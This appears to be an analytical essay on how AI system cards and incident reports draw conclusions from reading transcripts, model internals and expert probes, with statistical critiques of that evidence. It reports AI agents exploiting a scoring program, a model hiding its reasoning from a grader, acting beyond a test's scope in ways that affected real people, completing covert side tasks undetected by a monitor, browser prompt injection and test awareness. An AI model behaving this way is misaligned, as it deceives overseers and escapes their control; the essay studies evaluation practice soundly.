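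To study motive, AI readers tagged the reasoning of 100 agents that had joined the attack during its busiest hour for new arrivals. They tagged 97 as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Most agents therefore had both tags, so the tags don't show which motive mattered more. The AI readers also named a main motive for each agent, which was the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. But METR had no time to check these labels closely and thought the two motives were often hard to separate. The verbatim quotations don't show which motive mattered more either, because OpenAI limited METR to 30 and METR picked the ones it thought most important.

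The agents' behaviour is better evidence. They had found a way to produce the answers within hours of opening the board, two days before the attack. They kept going because they wrongly believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the answers. If they had wanted only the answers, they would have had little reason to continue.

Confirming that this worry caused the attack would require an experiment, such as giving similar agents a full description of the scoring and counting how many still joined in. METR could not have run this experiment on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI deactivated that model after the incident.

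## How do frontier system cards use inspection, and how does their practice compare?

METR's investigators had six days to study one incident, whereas a developer writes a system card about a whole model, from its knowledge of weapons to its honesty, while preparing a release. Most of the card's pages report automated tests, but several conclusions that matter to the release depend on people reading outputs, transcripts or displays of the model's internals.

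### Conclusions that rest on reading

The table lists five such conclusions from Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1.

| Conclusion | Who or what looked | What they looked at | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown severe misalignment is unlikely | Experts | "Hundreds" of transcripts, sampled "by a variety of means" | Automated audits, monitoring, analysis of internals |
| The model can't replace research staff | Anthropic's researchers and engineers | Their own daily use, and a collection of failures | A test on past engineering problems, capability trends, METR |
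| The model can't replace rare weapons expertise | Biologists, chemists and independent graders | Scenarios developed with the model, and the work of five teams | Automated biology tests |
| Monitoring found no sandbagging or long-term deception | AI monitors | Completions from internal use | Tests of how well the model evades a monitor |
| Successful attacks through a browser were of low severity | Staff | Every successful attack | A program decided which attacks had succeeded |

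The browser attacks are the best documented of the five. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in a web page to take control of a model that is browsing for a user. Anthropic ran 110 scenarios ten times each, and without safeguards 29 of the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded. Staff then checked by hand that all the successful attacks were in low-severity scenarios. Since they checked every success and readers know the total number of attempts, the main remaining doubt is whether staff judged severity correctly.

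The conclusion about research staff has a much vaguer basis. Anthropic collected cases in which Mythos 5.1 fell short of a skilled researcher, for instance by stating guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, or by exaggerating how complete its work was. Anthropic describes these weaknesses in general terms and quotes none of the cases. Impressions from daily work can still be good evidence for a coarse claim, because people working with the model would probably have noticed if it could do a senior researcher's job.

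Impressions of a model's usefulness are poor evidence for fine distinctions. Anthropic's other test for Mythos 5.1 was whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. When Mowshowitz rejected the company's verdict on Mythos 5.2, he cited a new METR estimate that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly 3. Nobody can distinguish a 1.9-fold speedup from a doubling by how useful a model feels. In an earlier survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company estimated that it sped up overall progress by a factor of less than two. The two figures measure different things, but METR suspected that the staff had overestimated.

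Developers sometimes give an impression more weight than a measurement. CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's engineers had solved. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse on it than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Anthropic suggests that this may be an artefact of the test, because its "qualitative sense" is that Mythos 5.1 is somewhat more useful for such work. This correction at least goes against Anthropic's interest in showing that the model is not too capable. Anthropic also offers a testable explanation for the lower score, that Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations.

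Outside testing adds less confidence than it seems to if the testers rely on the developer's own impressions. Anthropic cites METR's findings on Mythos 5.1 as consistent with its own assessment, but METR based them partly on an interview with an Anthropic researcher and the company's answers to a questionnaire. Only METR's own testing was independent, and in it the model performed below expert level on open-ended research and conceptual argument. For the next model, METR (2026) again relied partly on a questionnaire and an interview. METR drafted its summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed these arrangements, so readers can take them into account.

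### From "did not find" to "does not"

Anthropic words its conclusion about whether the model can replace research staff more firmly towards the front of the Mythos 5.1 card. In the detailed section, it writes that the model "does not seem close" to being able to replace them. In the summary of findings, the model "is not close", and in the executive summary it "remains well below the capability" of human staff. The evidence is the same each time, but someone who reads only the opening pages sees the firmest wording.

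A bigger jump occurs in Anthropic's risk assessment for Mythos Preview. Redwood Research quotes its conclusion that the model "does not possess any unknown propensities" that would raise alignment risk. The argument was that the assessment would probably have detected coherent misalignment. If "probably" means an 80% chance, and an assessor starts out 90% sure that the model is not coherently misaligned, then finding nothing has a likelihood ratio of at most 5 and raises that confidence to at most about 98%. This would be a good result, but it falls short of "does not". It also does not cover less coherent propensities, which the assessment would have been more likely to miss.

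Redwood's post adds that current assessments aren't critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe anyway. If so, confidence that deployment is safe comes more from prior beliefs about such models than from anything the assessors read. The later claim in Anthropic's August risk report, that unknown severe misalignment is "unlikely given our alignment assessment", fits the evidence better.

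Many conclusions about a new model are comparisons with the previous one. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk and that Opus 5 "shows no new concerning alignment properties". In August, after incidents in cybersecurity tests, it raised its risk estimate for its models from "very low" to "low". It said its arguments probably still supported "very low" but that it had become less certain. Comparing a new model with the previous one carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment. Readers of the new model's transcripts could correctly report "nothing new" about a problem that both models share.

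OpenAI made the wording of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) more cautious six days after publishing it. The company expanded the discussion of limitations to state that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and told readers to weigh the clean results alongside the remaining failures, the model's awareness of tests and the limits of monitoring.

OpenAI also reports comparisons that depend on how it chose the examples. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to challenging requests drawn from real use and human red-teaming. Such requests can show which model handles difficult cases better, but not how often either fails in ordinary use. Even the comparison would be unfair if the requests were chosen because the older model had failed on them. If two models each failed on a different 10% of requests,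 a test set made up of the older model's failures would give the older model a 100% failure rate and the newer one 0%.

Loose wording matters less when little depends on it. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than past ones. A customer can check this claim in an afternoon, but can't check whether the model has hidden propensities.

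### A transcript review

The review of "hundreds of transcripts" for Mythos 5.1 was part of a larger investigation, on which experts spent many person-days. Anthropic also generated tens of thousands of test transcripts, had models read many of them, and screened training runs for cheating. The review supports Claim 3.4 of the risk report, which concerns unknown severe misalignment.

How much confidence inspection adds depends heavily on how often the experts notice a problem in a transcript they read. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the transcripts were a random sample, pervasive misalignment would be visible in 5% of them, and the experts never raise a false alarm.

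| Reader sensitivity | Chance of finding nothing if the model is misaligned | Likelihood ratio of a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6% | about 170 |
| 50% | 8% | about 13 |
| 20% | 37% | about 2.7 |

An assessor who began at 70% confidence would end at about 99.7% if the readers were perfect and about 86% if they caught one problem in five. Anthropic could measure how often its expert readers catch problems by planting some in the transcripts they read. But if a misaligned model behaved well in every situation the sample covered, the ratio would be 1 in all three rows.

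The cybersecurity incidents suggest that this last possibility is the more serious. Anthropic acknowledges that outside evaluators caught them and its own evaluations did not. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one case, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the test's scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

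That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. A problem that common isn't hard to find in transcripts from the right situation. Even a reader who catches only one instance in five would have a better than 80% chance of flagging at least one of nine, if each miss is independent. More likely, the usual tests didn't cover the right situation, in which case reading more of their transcripts would not have helped. Anthropic notes that its automated audit still has little coverage of very long tasks and of several agents working together.

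The AI monitors have a measured error rate for one kind of problem. In LinuxArena, a test of whether a model can complete a covert side task undetected, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in up to 22% of attempts against a monitor that used Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor therefore missed at least 22% of the side tasks the model completed. If it performed the same way in real use, it would be at most about 4.5 times as likely to find nothing when there was no covert task as when there was one. It may miss far more of other kinds of task.

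Reassuring impressions can also lead people to gather less evidence later. In a passage reproduced in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic says it saw "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" in testing and early use, so it came to use the model broadly, often with more access and less frequent human interaction than it had allowed earlier models. It also disclosed rare failures that it found quite concerning. But if people watch a trusted model less closely, another month without alarming reports is weaker evidence than the month before.

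The hand review is more valuable for discovering problems than for ruling them out. Staff were reading by hand when they noticed the practice tasks that rewarded password guessing, and one such find can justify an audit of every similar task. The review adds a little to the automated evidence that nothing severe remains hidden, and more if the experts read situations the automated tests left out.

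### A case study of model internals

Reading a model's internals could in principle reveal what transcripts can't. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, describes an example from the Mythos Preview card. In one training episode, the model reasoned internally about how to hide its actions from a grader but wrote none of this in its scratchpad, the text in which it works through a problem.

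The interpretation depends on Anthropic's labels for certain features. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the card, lists labels such as "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic used gradients to identify which features affected the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the labels are correct.

The weight of this case depends on how often the "avoiding suspicion" feature is active when the model has nothing to hide. If the feature is active in 80% of episodes with concealment and 5% of episodes without it, its activity has a likelihood ratio of 16 for concealment. If the second figure is 40%, perhaps because the feature responds to any text about security, the ratio is only 2. Even with a ratio of 16, the example only supports the claim that the model concealed its reasoning in one episode, and can't show how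 often it does this or whether the released version does so.

Anthropic has also tested some of its readings by intervening on the model. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company looked for internal signs that Mythos Preview knew it was in a test, suppressed them, and studied whether its behaviour changed. Such an experiment can show whether the awareness affects what the model does.

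Awareness of a test seemed to shape a choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. An AI judge scored the transcripts, so estimates of the true share depend on the judge's error rates. If its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, correcting the flagged rate gives a true share of about 41%. If specificity is 70% and sensitivity is unchanged, the true share is about 22%. The increase since Mythos 5.1 would remain in both cases, at 10 and 13 percentage points respectively, provided the judge has the same error rates on both models.

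cheema argues that the more important omission is the effect on behaviour. The card gives readers little or no estimate of whether test awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This one number could change the meaning of the whole audit. Imagine that the audit found misbehaviour in 1% of transcripts, all of them among the 57% without test awareness. If awareness never prevented any misbehaviour, the rate without it would still be 1%. If it prevented misbehaviour in every one of the other 43%, the rate would be 44%. The truth is probably much nearer the lower figure, but the share of transcripts with test awareness can't establish that.

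### Expert probes and interviews

Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 can't replace rare weapons expertise rests largely on what experts saw when they worked with it. Biologists gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4. Those who had also evaluated Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower, and no expert has given any Claude model the top score. Reviewers also reported that the model rarely had novel ideas and kept returning to the same design however they prompted it.

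These judgements are more useful than an ordinary anecdote because the reviewers knew the subject and had a written scale. But the reviewers mostly tested an earlier version of the model that lacked its usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat more pronounced in that version, which would make the released model look less capable than it is. Anthropic easily found similar weaknesses in the released model, but conceded that the mismatch modestly lowered its confidence.

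In a separate exercise, five biologists each worked with an expert in using language models to design a defence against an invented crop disease. Two were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their submissions from the generalists', and the best generalist team outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees with the organisers that generalists with the model's help largely overcame the gap in expertise.

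Five teams are too few to support a conclusion either way. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three generalist teams, that would happen by chance one time in ten. All the teams had the model, so the exercise couldn't measure how much the model contributed. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without it, but none of them had tried the task that way. Results from a few teams working without the model would have been better evidence.

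The exercise for Mythos 5.2 was larger. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but they gave no submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model probably remains below the threshold but wants to know what score would have crossed it. A 3 is much more reassuring if the pass mark was 8 than if it was 4. Without a pass mark set beforehand, someone still has to rely on a general impression to turn the experts' scores into a decision.

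Experts have also interviewed models. According to *What Is Inside Claude Mythos Preview?* (Huang, 2026), the card for that model includes a psychodynamic assessment by a clinical psychiatrist. A psychiatrist can check an impression of a patient against the patient's history and later course, but nobody can check the method on a set of language models whose inner lives are known. The interview may suggest questions worth testing, but it would add very little confidence to a claim about the model's hidden motives.

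In Anthropic's automated interviews, Mythos 5.1 rated its circumstances as mildly positive and gave very consistent answers across interviews. Its most frequent concern was whether its self-reports were valid, and it often noted that training might be the only reason it answered positively. Answers produced only by training would be just as consistent, so repeating the interviews can't show whether the self-reports are valid.

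### What outside reviewers found

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because these depend on internal test software, private evaluation methods, a lot of computing power or settings that the public can't use.

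Eyeballed examples are even harder to verify than benchmark scores. Outsiders who lack Anthropic's exact test setup can still run a similar benchmark to see whether a score is plausible, but they can't reread private transcripts or repeat months of staff use. The analysis also identified a safeguard that lowers the model's performance on some advanced tasks without notifying the user. An outsider who saw a weak answer on such a task couldn't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had lowered its performance.

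Simula is most critical of how Anthropic presented its bad results. AISI's tests found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The card included this result, but Simula's researchers thought it was given too little prominence under a reassuring headline, and called this the clearest sign that Anthropic had presented the model as better than the evidence showed. The criticism is fair about emphasis, but readers also need the rates behind the ratio, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.7% and a rise from 10% to 70% would justify very different decisions.

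The researchers found regressions comparable to Anthropic's in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and similar limitations in Google's cards. They credited Anthropic with giving more information than either competitor about how its model compares with others and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in a model's training data. Their verdicts on tone and emphasis are also judgements from reading, but anyone can check them against the published cards.

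Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to assess in one respect, because outside reviewers could grade each claim separately. Reviewers could do something similar with Anthropic's risk report, which numbers its claims. They have much less to work with when a card moves from many test results to an overall rating.

### Reasons for leaving things out

Developers have good reasons to keep some material private. Transcripts from daily work may contain company secrets, and a biologist's session with a model may contain dangerous instructions. Anthropic withholds many of its measures of research speed as sensitive, and METR used one source about Mythos 5.1 that it could not disclose. But these reasons rarely apply to the number of transcripts, the rule for choosing them or the number of planted problems the readers caught. The best objection to publishing such figures is that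 details of what a monitor misses could help a later model or a malicious user evade it. A developer could give those details to an outside reviewer and publish only the overall miss rate.

Time is a more serious constraint. Anthropic published cards in June, July, September and November 2026, and limited internal use had already weakened its evidence on Mythos 5.1. IST reports that Anthropic introduced a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview as an agent. Reviewers can notice a glaring problem in a day, but they can't gain much experience with tasks that take a week.

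One day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation because it had come from Claude Opus 4.6. Even a careful reading of that example would have taught readers nothing about Mythos Preview. Two days later, Anthropic corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) to clarify that red-teamers had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system. Both changes appear in public change logs, which is good practice, but the model was already in use inside the company when Anthropic made them.

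A developer on a fast schedule can still set a selection rule in advance, because it can write the rule once and reuse it for every model. Measuring reader sensitivity takes longer, but the developer can reuse the result for several releases if the readers and the kinds of problem stay the same. Anthropic also says that it may skip resource-intensive investigations, such as trials of how much a model helps its users, for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. Skipping them is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound.

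Readers also have limited time. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a card more than 200 pages long, concentrates on what changed, and an earlier review in the same series, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, glosses over what had not changed much. A weak method that stays the same from card to card may therefore get less scrutiny each time.

The length of the cards is a reason not to print hundreds of transcripts, but it doesn't justify leaving out the figures readers need to interpret them. A developer could give those figures in two lines, as in this example with invented numbers: "We read 120 transcripts drawn at random from staff use and 200 flagged by a monitor, and our readers caught 14 of 20 planted problems."

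### How the three kinds of document compare

Anthropic gave a fuller account of the AISI incident. It examined one transcript in depth, went through the other eight in which the model exceeded its instructions, and gave the total of 43 runs, so readers can compare the most striking case with the rest. An independent report appeared on the same day. However, an incident report has a narrower task than a system card, and interpretability researchers can often choose a question small enough to include proper controls. Practice also varies within each group, so the table describes only the works discussed here.

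| | Interpretability papers | Red-teaming and incident reports | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed selection | Often the strongest activations; better papers sample the whole range or admit to picking clear cases | People search for failures; METR and Anthropic explain how they gathered transcripts | From "every successful attack" to "a variety of means" |
| Denominator | Usually known, such as the number of features or prompts tried | Clear in some reports (nine of 43 runs), missing from many anecdotes | Exact for automated tests, rough for reading by hand |
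| Blinding | Occasional, as when a rater scored features and neurons without knowing which was which | Occasional, as when an annotator labelled runs without seeing an AI judge's verdicts | Difficult for daily use, because staff know which model they are using |
| Null comparison | Increasingly common, with random directions or networks | Often lacking in studies of scheming | Mostly earlier models, which may share the problem |
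| Independent reading | Often by the researchers themselves, though others can repeat work on open models | Strongest when outsiders such as METR or AISI have the transcripts | Outside testers for some claims, partly relying on the developer's information |
| Strength of claim | Usually limited to particular features, prompts or models | Strong on existence, weaker on frequency and motive | Broad, such as "low" risk from the whole model |
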